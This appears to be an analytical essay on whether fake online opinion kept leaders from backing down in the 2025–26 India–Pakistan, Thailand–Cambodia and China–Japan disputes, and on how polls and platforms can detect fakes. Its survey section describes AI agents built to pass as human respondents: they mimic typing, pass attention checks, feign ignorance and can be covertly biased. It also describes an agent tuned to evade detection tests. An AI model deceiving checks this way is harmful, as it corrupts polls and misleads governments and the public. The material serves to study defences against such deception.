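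By then, both governments had carried out their threats. Modi had promised punishment and bombed Pakistan, and Pakistan had promised to hit back and attacked Indian bases that morning. Both could stop without breaking their word, so the ceasefire provides little evidence about audience costs in the strict sense. The pressure to keep fighting came from hawks who wanted more than their leaders had promised.

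False war news probably added to that pressure. On the night of 8 May, several Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the Pakistani port of Karachi. Someone used AI to alter footage of a press conference by the Pakistani army's chief spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, so that he seemed to admit losing two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated the false admission. Other people passed off scenes from the video game *Arma 3* as combat footage.

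All of this faked events rather than opinions, so it wasn't synthetic public pressure, but it could have produced real pressure. If people on the prime minister's side of the island dispute believed that her navy had already sunk the neighbour's fleet, they would see a ceasefire as throwing away a victory. Indians who went to bed thinking that Karachi was burning had a similar reason to feel cheated by the ceasefire two days later.

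Some of them directed their anger at Vikram Misri, the civil servant who heads India's foreign ministry and had announced the ceasefire on television. Social media users called him a traitor, abused his daughter and spread her personal details. He restricted access to his X account. Opposition politicians, former diplomats and civil servants' associations defended him.

Misri only announced the government's decision, and the abuse came afterwards, so it cannot have influenced that decision. It could still affect a later crisis if officials become less willing to be publicly associated with a compromise. It is unclear whether fake accounts took part. A swarm of them could produce abuse like this, but so could India's many real nationalists on their own.

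The clearest evidence of an organised fake network comes from Pakistan, but it is only loosely connected to the fighting. In a March 2026 report, Meta attributed a network of 23 Facebook accounts, eight pages and 14 Instagram accounts to Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the Pakistani military's publicity wing. Chaudhry, the spokesman in the altered video, runs ISPR. About 64,000 accounts followed the pages, and the network spent around $3,000 on advertisements.

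The operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a Pakistani province with a long separatist insurgency. They used stolen photographs of people in regional dress and posted compliments about Baloch culture. They used AI at almost every stage, including to help identify people to target, write posts in English and Urdu, and create lifelike "journalists" who appeared in video interviews. Comments apparently written by AI praised Pakistan's government and criticised its regional rivals.

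Such comments could make Pakistanis seem more united against India than they are. However, Meta says the network mainly aimed to promote national unity to a domestic audience, and removed it in the last three months of 2025, well after the ceasefire. A state that already runs fake patriotic accounts at home could quickly use them in a crisis, but Meta does not link this network to the events of May, so its findings are not evidence that Pakistan did so.

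An earlier case involving Pakistan's military comes closer. In April 2019, Facebook removed a network that it linked to ISPR employees. DFRLab's *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network* found that its pages had openly derided India, especially after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian police in Kashmir that February. India responded to the bombing with air strikes. Pakistan then shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, but released him two days later. The pages, which Pakistan's military apparently ran, did not prevent Pakistan from taking this conciliatory step.

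If fabrication delayed the ceasefire of 2025, it did so by a few days at most, because the whole conflict lasted only four. Even a short delay could be dangerous between two nuclear powers, and some of the heaviest strikes came in the final hours. But a simpler explanation for the timing is that both militaries had hit targets they could boast about, and the United States was pressing both governments to stop.

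Each government then told its public that it had won. Modi said India had only paused its operations. India also insisted that the two armies had arranged the ceasefire directly, although Donald Trump had announced it first and claimed the credit. This suggests Indian leaders worried about seeming to give in to foreign pressure. Pakistan celebrated a victory and promoted its army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal. Angry crowds, real or fake, did not stop either government from backing down once it could describe doing so as a success.

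### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025

Paetongtarn could claim no such success. On 28 May 2025, Thai and Cambodian soldiers exchanged fire in a disputed border area, and a Cambodian soldier died. On 15 June, she telephoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister and the father of its current one, who had long been a friend of her family. She called him "uncle", told him that she would take care of anything he wanted, and said that the Thai general commanding troops in the area belonged to the other side.

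Part of the recording leaked on 18 June, and Hun Sen then published the full conversation. Paetongtarn confirmed it was real, said her friendly tone had been a negotiating tactic, and apologised. The same day, Bhumjaithai, the second-largest party in her coalition, left the government. Thousands of protesters gathered in Bangkok on 28 June to demand her resignation. In quarterly polls by Thailand's National Institute of Development Administration, the share of people who preferred her as prime minister fell from 30.9 percent in March to 9.2 percent in late June.

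A group of senators accused her of violating ethical standards, and the Constitutional Court suspended her on 1 July and removed her on 29 August. The suspension came two weeks after the phone call, sooner than any election could have punished her.

People objected to Paetongtarn's deference to a foreign leader and her criticism of a Thai general during a confrontation. That is closer to hawkish pressure, mixed with anger about disloyalty to the army. It was not an audience cost, because she had not made a threat and then failed to carry it out. A leader who took the same position without insulting the general might have stayed in office.

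The politicians who brought her down had other motives. Bhumjaithai was already fighting her party for control of the interior ministry, and its leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, became prime minister that September. Thai courts had also removed several earlier prime ministers allied with the Shinawatra family, including her immediate predecessor, over matters unrelated to Cambodia. The call gave her rivals a strong case when many voters agreed with them. It is hard to tell how much the call would have contributed to her downfall if the court had been friendlier.

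Hun Sen's behaviour is hard to explain with the theory that a leader should want a rival to be free to back down. Thailand's prime minister offered on the phone to be accommodating, and he helped to end her premiership. He may have wanted something other than a concession, such as revenge on the Shinawatras or patriotic support at home. He reduced her room to back down with little effort, by publishing a genuine recording. A fabricated one would have been riskier, since she could have denied it.

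The worst fighting came after Paetongtarn Shinawatra had lost control of the Thai government. Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days from 24 July, while an acting prime minister led Thailand. They stopped after talks in Malaysia and a threat from Trump to hold up trade deals. Fighting resumed in December, when Anutin was prime minister. On 12 December, Trump announced that both sides had agreed to stop. Anutin, who had just dissolved parliament for an early election, replied that Thailand would keep fighting until it no longer felt threatened. The two countries agreed to another ceasefire on 27 December.

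Anutin had seen what happened to a prime minister who sounded conciliatory, and he was about to face voters, so he had good reason to expect a penalty for an early ceasefire. But his government could also have delayed because it thought it was winning and wanted to hold more ground first. He did stop the fighting before the election.

The two governments accused each other of spreading fake news. In July, for example, Cambodian social media users shared a picture of an aircraft dropping a cloud of pink powder as proof that Thailand was using poison gas. The aircraft was fighting a wildfire in California. Like the false reports about Karachi, this picture could make real people angrier, but it did not impersonate them.

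Paetongtarn's fall can be explained without fake accounts, although they may well have joined the nationalist arguments in both countries. The recording was genuine, the protesters gathered in person in Bangkok, the coalition partner had 69 members of parliament, and the judges had the legal power to dismiss her. Ten thousand fake angry comments would probably not have made her position much worse.

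### What did Takaichi say about Taiwan?

Takaichi's dispute with China has involved no fighting, but it has produced far more evidence of fake accounts. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after taking office, she said in reply to questions in parliament that a crisis over Taiwan could create a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Japanese law allows the use of force to help another country in such a situation, in which an attack on a country with close ties to Japan also endangers Japan.

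China claims Taiwan as its own territory. According to Jiji Press' *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China Summit* (2026), her remark apparently went further than those of previous prime ministers. China demanded that she withdraw it, restricted exports of rare earths, which Japanese industry needs, and urged its citizens not to visit Japan.

Takaichi's words were less of a threat than Beijing made them sound. Sinopsis' *China's "Special Cognitive Warfare Operation" Against Japan and Its Trajectory*, which takes Tokyo's side, examined the transcript and found that she never said Japan would intervene in a war over Taiwan. She said that Japan could not legally send its forces to another country to defend it. Sinopsis concludes that she had in mind support for American forces, and that Beijing used the remark as a pretext for a campaign it had already prepared.

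Since nobody has attacked Taiwan, Takaichi has had no threat to carry out or abandon. Withdrawing the remark would be like the prime minister in the island dispute cancelling her ultimatum before its deadline. Although this would not strictly be backing down, people who dislike inconsistency or weakness might punish it in much the same way.

Takaichi could back down by publicly retracting her remarks, as China demanded, or by quietly returning to the vague language of her predecessors. She began doing the latter almost at once. Asia News Network's *Japan PM Takaichi reflects on Taiwan comments* (2025) reports that on 10 November she told parliament she should "refrain from making explicit remarks" about specific scenarios. In the same session, she refused to retract her earlier remarks, saying they matched the government's existing view. A week later, Japan sent a senior envoy to assure China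 that Japanese policy had not changed. Michigan Public's *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025) reports that China's foreign ministry again told her to retract her remarks.

Her caution had ended by 26 January 2026, when she raised a Taiwan crisis again in a television debate two weeks before a general election. Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026) quotes her as saying that Japan would have to rescue Japanese and American citizens, and that the alliance with the United States would collapse if Japan ran away while American forces were under attack. A leader who feared that voters would punish her for the original remark would be unlikely to return to the subject during a campaign.

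In November 2026, she travelled to Shenzhen, China, for a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. She said that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since Japan and China established relations in 1972, and declined to discuss hypothetical conflicts. Chinese state media treated this as insufficient. Global Times' *Takaichi claims to stick to bilateral diplomatic document with China* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman saying that Japan had to honour its commitments in actions as well as statements. An opinion article in the same state-run newspaper, *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous 'survival-threatening situation' remarks* (2026), called a retraction the first step towards better relations.

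Takaichi has therefore softened her language at times without making the one concession that China wants. Japan has lost Chinese visitors because of this refusal. Global Times, citing Japan's tourism agency, reports that 379,500 people visited from mainland China in October 2026, 47 percent fewer than a year earlier. It was the eleventh monthly fall in a row.

### How much of the support for her was genuine?

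Many Japanese people agreed with Takaichi from the start. *A Strong Second Month for Takaichi Sanae in the Polls* (2025) reports a survey by the newspaper Nikkei in which 55 percent called her remark appropriate, and one by the Mainichi in which 50 percent saw nothing wrong with it. Her government's approval rating also stayed high, ranging from 67 to 75.9 percent in six polls from one weekend in December (Taipei Times, 2025).

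However, the Japanese public was divided over whether to fight for Taiwan. When the news agency Kyodo asked in November whether Japan should exercise collective self-defence if China attacked Taiwan, 48.8 percent were in favour and 44.2 percent against, according to Reuters' *Japanese divided on military response to China over Taiwan, Kyodo poll shows* (2025). Jiji Press' *40 Pct in Japan Support Takaichi's Remarks on Taiwan* reports that in an interview survey the following month, 39.5 percent thought the remark appropriate, 25.4 percent did not, and 35.1 percent could not choose or did not know.

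The undecided third may explain why support was so much lower in the Jiji survey than in Nikkei's. People often say they don't know when a survey lets them, but may lean towards a popular new prime minister when pressed for an answer. Their number also means that much of the public had no firm opinion for a fabricator to overcome.

None of these polls included a question about how people would view Takaichi if she withdrew the remark, so we cannot tell from them how much support she would have lost by doing so.

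Support for Takaichi's China policy had fallen by November 2026. *日本首相高市早苗的对华政策支持率，已降至其就任以来的最低水平* (熊, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, reports two Japanese polls. In the conservative Yomiuri's poll, approval had dropped to 44 percent, from 62 percent a year before. In the left-leaning Asahi's, 67 percent expected no improvement in relations with China while she was in office, up from 44 percent. The article also quotes Hiromi Murakami, a political scientist at Temple University's Tokyo campus, who thinks Takaichi will not risk losing the conservatives who praised her remark, because every bill she passes depends on their support in her party.

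A third poll, by the conservative newspaper Sankei and the broadcaster FNN, is consistent with that explanation. It found that 50 percent of people approved of the government's position on China. Among the government's supporters, 68.1 percent approved and 20.4 percent did not, while among its opponents 21.1 percent approved and 71.3 percent did not. *產經民調：日本人過半「認同」高市早苗內閣對中國立場* (洪, 2026) reports that approval was also relatively high among supporters of Sanseito, a nationalist opposition party.

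Most of the disapproval of Takaichi's China policy in the Yomiuri's poll probably came from people who wanted a calmer relationship with China. If many had wanted her to be tougher, we would expect to find them among Sanseito's voters, but those voters tended to approve. The fall in the poll therefore gave a prime minister who followed the average voter more reason to soften her position in late 2026 than in late 2025, while one who followed her own supporters had little reason to change.

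Takaichi's overall popularity is a poor guide to what voters think of the dispute. *Takaichi Cabinet's disapproval rating hits record high* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports a Mainichi poll from the last weekend of November in which her cabinet's approval fell to 41 percent and disapproval rose to a record 45 percent. The Mainichi linked the fall to criticism of her education minister, who had invited government officials to political fundraising events. Sixty-three percent of respondents wanted him to resign.

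### The operation against Takaichi

The best-documented fake campaign in the Taiwan dispute started before the dispute itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, before Takaichi became prime minister, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

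The plan had six parts. The operators would spread negative comments about her and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would attack her stance on immigration by posing as foreign residents and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians. They would use fake accounts and real Japanese internet users to create pressure over the cost of living. They would stir up anger about American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. They would also post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

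ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. The report covered every theme except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI searched the internet for a hashtag named in the status report, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". It found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a site popular with Japanese artists. Some contained cartoons that linked Takaichi to a nationalist group or complained that American beef was taking over the Japanese market. One Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI did not think its models had produced any of this material.

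In November, similar accounts adopted a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag, which suggests somebody had noticed the first one sounded foreign. They also began to attack her for the Taiwan remark. One post accused her of threatening to start a war with China and called her one of the most dangerous women in the world.

Almost nobody saw these posts. As of 28 November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views, the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically drew no reaction. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. This admission of failure is fairly believable, because an official reporting to superiors would normally want to sound successful. But OpenAI could not see everything, and posts that platforms removed early may have had more readers.

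The fake complaints to politicians would have been the most direct way to distort Japanese leaders' view of public opinion. The plan included them, but OpenAI describes no such email reaching a politician. The complaints were also about immigration, not Taiwan, so even hundreds of them would have given members of parliament no reason to think that voters opposed a retraction.

The user's other status reports describe a much larger effort against dissidents and foreign critics, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, told reporters it was "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. Despite the size of the effort, hardly anyone watched its videos about Takaichi.

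### Other accounts that attacked her

Investigators have reported larger networks since then. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media* describes an investigation by the Yomiuri and Sakana AI, a Tokyo AI developer. They analysed 400,000 posts critical of Japan, 320,000 from X and the rest from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Criticism was sparse in the first days after Takaichi's remark, except for a brief rise on 10 November, when China's foreign ministry condemned her. It surged on 13 and 14 November, when China summoned Japan's ambassador. The Yomiuri judged it highly likely that the Chinese government had begun large-scale posting after watching Japan's response for six days.

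The timing fits that conclusion, but it would look similar if real people had been reacting to the news. When a foreign ministry summons an ambassador, the news coverage prompts people to post. Chinese state media were also campaigning openly. On 18 November, the state broadcaster CCTV called Takaichi a "troublemaker" in a music video, according to Kok (2025) in *From hip-hop song to satirical cartoons, China-Japan row ratchets up online*. Sakana AI (2026) says on its project page that its system extracts narratives from posts and generates hypotheses about them. To show that the posts were fabricated, investigators would also need evidence about who controlled the accounts.

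More accounts appeared around the election of 8 February 2026. Nikkei found about 400 China-linked accounts that spread hashtags such as one calling Takaichi a traitor to the people, according to Asia Business Daily. In another article, the same newspaper reports that a research firm identified about 3,000 accounts, of which 1,000 posted claims against her and 2,000 shared them. One claim was that she bought votes from the Unification Church, a controversial religious group. The Japanese in the posts often read like a translation, and some images seemed to be AI-generated.

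In a third count, described by BusinessWorld, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found 327 accounts. The foundation is a Washington group that campaigns for a tougher American security policy. Nearly half of the accounts attacked Trump over fentanyl, so the network's posts were not only about Japan. The three counts may overlap, so adding them would probably exaggerate the number of accounts.

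Takaichi's party won the election in a landslide, so the accounts did not create a public revolt against her, though she might have won by even more without them. The result also gave her strong evidence that online hostility did not represent the voters.

### Did the fake accounts make a retraction harder?

All of these campaigns attacked Takaichi for being too hawkish or over matters unrelated to China. If she had mistaken them for Japanese public opinion, they should have encouraged her to retract. The theory of a rival's motives predicts this, because China gains when its opponent gives way. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Cognitive Warfare Targets Japan's Security Normalization* likewise argues that Beijing wants to contain Takaichi's plans for a stronger military and has tried to discredit her since she became party leader.

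In December 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that disinformation could limit the "policy space" of the prime minister's government. That projection could come true in two ways. Fake criticism might make a tough policy harder to sustain. It might also make a softer policy harder to defend, because voters who know that Beijing is attacking their prime minister with fake accounts may see any concession as surrender.

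Under the second possibility, fabricated opinion did reduce a leader's room to back down, although by accident, but there is little evidence for this. Takaichi had refused to retract by 10 November, before the surge in posts and months before OpenAI exposed the operation. Her approval rating was also high before most voters could have heard of any fake accounts. China's open pressure, including trade restrictions and public demands, gave her supporters a much more visible reason to see a retraction as surrender.

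Her own views may explain her refusal better than any kind of public pressure. She may believe that the remark was correct, or that withdrawing it would teach China that economic punishment works. Murakami's explanation, that she fears losing conservative supporters, is plausible and fits the polls. Lü Chao, a Chinese academic, told Global Times that she is trying to satisfy business leaders who want stable relations while keeping the support of the right. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting her as beholden to the right, but Murakami, in Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion.

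Neither of them knows what penalty Takaichi expects. Outsiders can see that she has not retracted her position and that her supporters like it, but they cannot see whether that support is why she hasn't.

The standoff continued as of late November 2026. That month, China's foreign ministry complained that the Japanese authorities "have not moved at all", according to state news agency Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026).

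### Comparing the three crises

| Crisis | What the leader had said | Strongest real pressure | Known fabrication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | Both governments promised to strike, and did | Nationalists who wanted to fight on | Altered and mislabelled war footage | Both stopped after four days and claimed victory |
| Thailand–Cambodia | Paetongtarn made no threat, and sounded conciliatory | Coalition partner, protesters, senators and judges | False pictures of the fighting | She lost office, and later governments fought and then agreed to ceasefires |
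| China–Japan | An attack on Taiwan could let Japan use force | Takaichi's own conservative supporters | China-linked accounts that attacked her | She softened her wording at times but did not retract |

No one has shown that fake demands for a harder line kept any of these leaders from backing down. The fabrications in the two armed conflicts mostly concerned battlefield events, and the fake critics in Japan pushed for a concession. The leader who suffered most for seeming soft lost office because of a genuine recording.

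The people who could punish these leaders quickly were also few and easy to identify. Bhumjaithai's leaders could leave Paetongtarn's coalition within hours, and nine judges could suspend her within two weeks. Approval of Takaichi's China policy fell 18 points nationwide, but she kept her position, and the policy remained popular with the supporters she needed.

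## How can a government tell real public anger from fake during a crisis?

Takaichi could check the online hostility against an election result, but few leaders can hold an election in the middle of a crisis. With two days left before her deadline, the prime minister in the island dispute could commission a poll, ask social media companies which of the angry accounts are fake, or phone some of the people who have written to her party. In future, a leader might also be able to count only the accounts whose owners have proved they are separate human beings.

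A method for telling real public anger from fake is useful to a leader only if it gives her an answer before her deadline. She also needs to know how often it mistakes fake people for real ones and real people for fake ones, which citizens it leaves out, and who could misuse it.

### Fake anger and unrepresentative anger

Identifying fake posts doesn't tell a government what voters think, because the people who write real posts may not represent everyone else. Suppose 10,000 posts call a retreat from an island a betrayal, and investigators prove that bots wrote 8,000 of them. The people who wrote the other 2,000 could be a tiny minority, or millions who didn't post could agree with them. Even if real people had written all 10,000 posts, nine in ten voters might still welcome a retreat.

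| | Most voters would punish a retreat | Most voters would accept a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Bots wrote the posts | Exposing the bots does not make a retreat safe | The posts are misleading |
| Real people wrote the posts | The posts are an accurate warning | The posts come from a vocal minority |

She can examine the accounts to learn whether they are genuine, and use a good poll to learn how widespread the anger is. The poll usually matters more to her decision about the island, while examining the accounts helps if she wants to find out whether a foreign government is interfering. A small angry minority could still remove her if it included enough of her own members of parliament, but her party's managers can telephone them to find out how many it includes.

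### How do pollsters find people?

In probability sampling, a pollster picks names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a country's population register or its home addresses, and contacts the people chosen. In an opt-in poll, people sign themselves up, often after seeing an online ad that offers small payments for answering surveys. Opt-in polls are faster and cheaper, but anyone can join, including people who lie about who they are.

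Pollsters weight opt-in answers to match the population, for instance by counting young men's answers more heavily if too few young men took part. Langer Research Associates (2026) cites eight studies in which such adjustments did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. Weighting can also magnify fraud, because a fake respondent who claims to be a young man then counts for more than one person.

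Opinion polls can include fraudulent responses, as a British poll about churchgoing did. In April 2025, the Bible Society, a Christian charity, used an opt-in YouGov poll to report that 12 percent of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8 percent in 2018. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result by a few points. It had failed to apply some of its anti-fraud measures properly. YouGov did not describe the respondents as automated, so AI may not have been involved.

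NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports a survey of people chosen at random from Britain's list of postal addresses. Five percent of adults attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, compared with 8 percent in 2018.

YouGov said that fraudulent respondents have a bigger effect in hard-to-reach groups, because fewer genuine respondents are available. In the island crisis, a newspaper might want to know what fishing families on the nearest coast think. If a panel had only 40 people from these families, another 20 pretending to belong to them could reverse the result. It would also take time to discover the mistake. The Bible Society did not learn of the problem until March 2026, almost a year after it published its report.

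### An AI program that answers polls

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a synthetic respondent to see whether AI could pass as a survey participant. One part of the program reads the questions on the survey page and enters the answers. It pauses for as long as a person would need to read, moves the mouse like a person, and makes and corrects typing mistakes. The other part, a language model, chooses the answers. Before each survey, the program gives the model an age, sex, race, level of education, income and home state. The model also keeps a record of its earlier answers to avoid contradicting itself.

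Surveys often include attention checks, which are simple questions or instructions that a careless person or a crude bot would get wrong. The synthetic respondent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 checks. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution word for word. The synthetic respondent declined these 97.7 percent of the time, usually by pretending not to know.

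Westwood then biased the program by adding a sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China. The share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3 percent to 11.7 percent. The program still answered in good English when he gave it instructions in Russian, Mandarin or Korean. Each survey cost about five cents to complete.

Westwood examined how many fake answers it would take to mislead the public, using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign that averaged 1,599 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 synthetic respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the poll's margin of error.

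These numbers are so small because the election was close. In a poll of 1,500 people about the island, 30 fake hawks would create a false majority against a retreat if real voters split 51 to 49 in favor of accepting one. If real voters split 60 to 40, it would take more than 250. Adding only 75 fake hawks to that sample in place of real voters would raise the hawkish share from 40 to 43 percent, which would probably not change the prime minister's decision. But a sudden crisis may produce only one poll, leaving the government without the many others it could compare in an election.

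### What did the pollsters reply?

Survey researchers objected that a synthetic respondent can complete one survey much more easily than it can go undetected in a well-run panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that some survey companies track each participant's devices and past answers, and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. A synthetic respondent would have to build a believable history without triggering these checks. Westwood accepts that a fabricator would need to create accounts and then get the panel to select them.

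Gordon adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that Westwood never compared his program's answers with those of real people. The program could name about 75 percent of American state capitals, which is suspiciously good. Gordon works for Prolific, which supplies participants for online surveys. He also co-wrote the reply to Westwood, so the two responses are not independent.

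Each side has asked the other for evidence that outsiders can check. Westwood withheld the code that enters answers into live surveys, to prevent misuse. Prolific says its detection tool separated AI programs from people without error, but it has not let outside researchers test the tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used the tool. In that study, fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that was probably machine-written. On Mechanical Turk, where Levy and colleagues found their respondents, the figure was about 16 percent.

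People who cheat for money may be a larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman says that suspected bots in surveys were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. They add errors to a poll, but they don't care what it shows about the island.

The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who took a survey in person, and kept the five that real people almost never failed and ordinary AI agents often failed. Of the in-person respondents, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. Online, the share was 6 percent on Prolific, between 8.6 and 19.6 percent on five other platforms, and 41 percent on Mechanical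 Turk.

Some of those who failed were probably real people who had pasted in text or looked up answers. But the results suggest that a pollster's choice of platform matters a great deal, and they weaken Westwood's claim that such programs are nearly undetectable. The most effective test examined how respondents typed. Westwood's 99.8 percent pass rate does not cover typing because, to save time, he had collected his answers without running the part of the program that types. When Zhang and colleagues gave commercial AI agents an improved version of his instructions and let them work alone, the tests caught every one.

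One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that always passed the four he tried to evade. The agent took an average of 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run per survey, which paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way, but a government trying to influence a crisis would not need to. At that price, the 250 fake hawks in the island poll would cost it less than $1,600. It would be harder to get 250 accounts onto the panel and find out which tests the pollster used. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing the tests so that they are harder to anticipate.

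### Which real people do the filters remove?

Stricter checks on poll respondents may also throw out genuine ones. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of screening 11,114 Americans who had answered an opt-in survey in November 2024. The first used trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station, and ten percent said they had. The second was a commercial service that checks people before a survey starts. The third asked for people's names and addresses and kept only those found in a database of registered voters.

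| Screening method | Respondents removed | Remaining respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Remaining respondents who gave nonsensical or otherwise suspect written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Voter database | 64% | 12% | Almost unchanged |

Hardly anyone answering honestly would say yes to so many of these questions, so a high figure in the third column suggests that many fake respondents remain. Matching people to the voter database removed almost two-thirds of the sample and made this problem worse. Among people who agreed to give their names and addresses, 12 percent said yes to at least 10 questions, compared with 3 percent of those who refused, so those who refused were more likely to be genuine. Some of those who agreed seem to have given a real voter's details, perhaps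 not their own.

A government that required people to give their names before it considered their opinions about the island could make the same mistake. It would miss citizens who were afraid to identify themselves, and it would still count fake messages sent under names from a stolen voter list.

### Why not recruit the panel before the crisis?

The simplest way to keep fake people out of a poll is to prevent anyone from volunteering for it. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains that the American research organisation draws home addresses at random and mails invitations to join its panel. Each member has one account and answers fewer than two surveys a month, paid at an average of $11 per survey. Pew calculates that someone who used AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month, compared with perhaps $30,000 a month from running five fake accounts on opt-in survey sites.

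The low pay would not discourage a foreign government. But it could not enrol its own bots, because Pew chooses whom to invite. It would have to identify real members of the panel and bribe or hack them one at a time. Westwood thinks samples drawn from addresses are probably immune to synthetic respondents.

Recruiting survey respondents by letter takes far too long for a crisis that lasts a few days. A standing panel avoids the delay because its members have agreed in advance to answer questions. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its panel in one week that February. CNN and the survey firm SSRS worked faster after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on the night of 21 June 2025. They questioned about 1,000 members of a similar panel by text message on 22 and 23 June, and 56 percent disapproved of the strikes. In the Netherlands, a research institute at Tilburg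 University has run a panel drawn from the population register since 2007, mainly for academic research.

A prime minister could get a rough answer from such a panel in an evening. If 400 people replied, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. That is enough to distinguish a country that favours retreat 60 to 40 from one that is evenly divided. But the people who reply within hours may differ from those who reply the next day. They might be angrier, or spend more time reading the news.

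A standing panel would also let her compare opinion before and after the anger appeared. If the pollster had asked the same people a month earlier how they would judge a leader who dropped a threat over the island, their new answers would show whether their views had hardened. Any hardening would be a real danger to her, even if bots had caused some of it.

Even a good panel leaves people out. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3 percent for its survey, after accounting for people who never joined the panel and those who later left. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for the possibility that the missing people dislike pollsters more than others do. If the army had evacuated the coast opposite the island, letters and text messages might also fail to reach the families with the most to lose.

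Who controls the results matters as much as how people are sampled. If the prime minister's office owned the panel, it could publish polls that supported her and hide those that did not, so voters and foreign governments would have little reason to believe what it published. A university or statistics agency that had promised to publish every result would be more credible, but the prime minister might not want the neighbour to learn that her voters would accept a retreat.

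Even the best panel cannot stop someone from inventing another poll. In August 2026, an organisation admitted that it had invented polls, with no respondents, as a "short-term social experiment". According to AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, at least one news outlet, some websites that compile polls and a political candidate had shared the results. Before a newspaper reports that the country would never forgive a retreat, it should at least find out whether anyone conducted the poll and how they reached people.

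### What can social media companies see?

A platform can search for fake accounts within minutes if it already has the tools running. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, and that outsiders audit the results. The scans test whether accounts are independent of one another, so nobody has to decide which opinions are true.

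Real people also coordinate. After the prime minister's televised speech, thousands of nationalists might post the same slogan within ten minutes because a party newsletter asked them to. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts, and that a fabricator could train a swarm to imitate such campaigns.

A detector's errors could mislead a government. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 accounts are posting about the island and 5,000 of them are bots. A detector that catches 90 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real people would flag 4,500 bots and 4,750 real people. The prime minister's staff would be wrong about most of the flagged accounts if they called them all bots, but if they ignored the detector, they would have no way of spotting the 4,500 fakes.

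Who runs the detector also matters. Fake accounts can make a platform look busier to advertisers, so the company has a reason to miss some. A government could abuse the power to order removals by punishing platforms that carry criticism. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest audited figures on how much traffic comes from bots, and financial pressure, such as excluding platforms from advertising markets if they do not comply. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", an international network of universities, campaign groups and other institutions that would publish verified reports of serious incidents. These reports might help a government after a crisis, but investigators would struggle to verify a report within two days.

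Outside researchers can check a company's claims only if they can see its data. European Union rules that took effect in October 2025 allow approved researchers to request data that large platforms do not publish, but approval can take months. A government that wanted such a check during a crisis would need researchers who already had access before the crisis began.

### Does it help to know where an account is?

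In November 2025, X introduced "About this account", which shows an estimate of the country or region where an account is based. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) explains that X bases this estimate on the internet addresses the account uses over time. The paper also reports that accounts that had misrepresented their location became less active.

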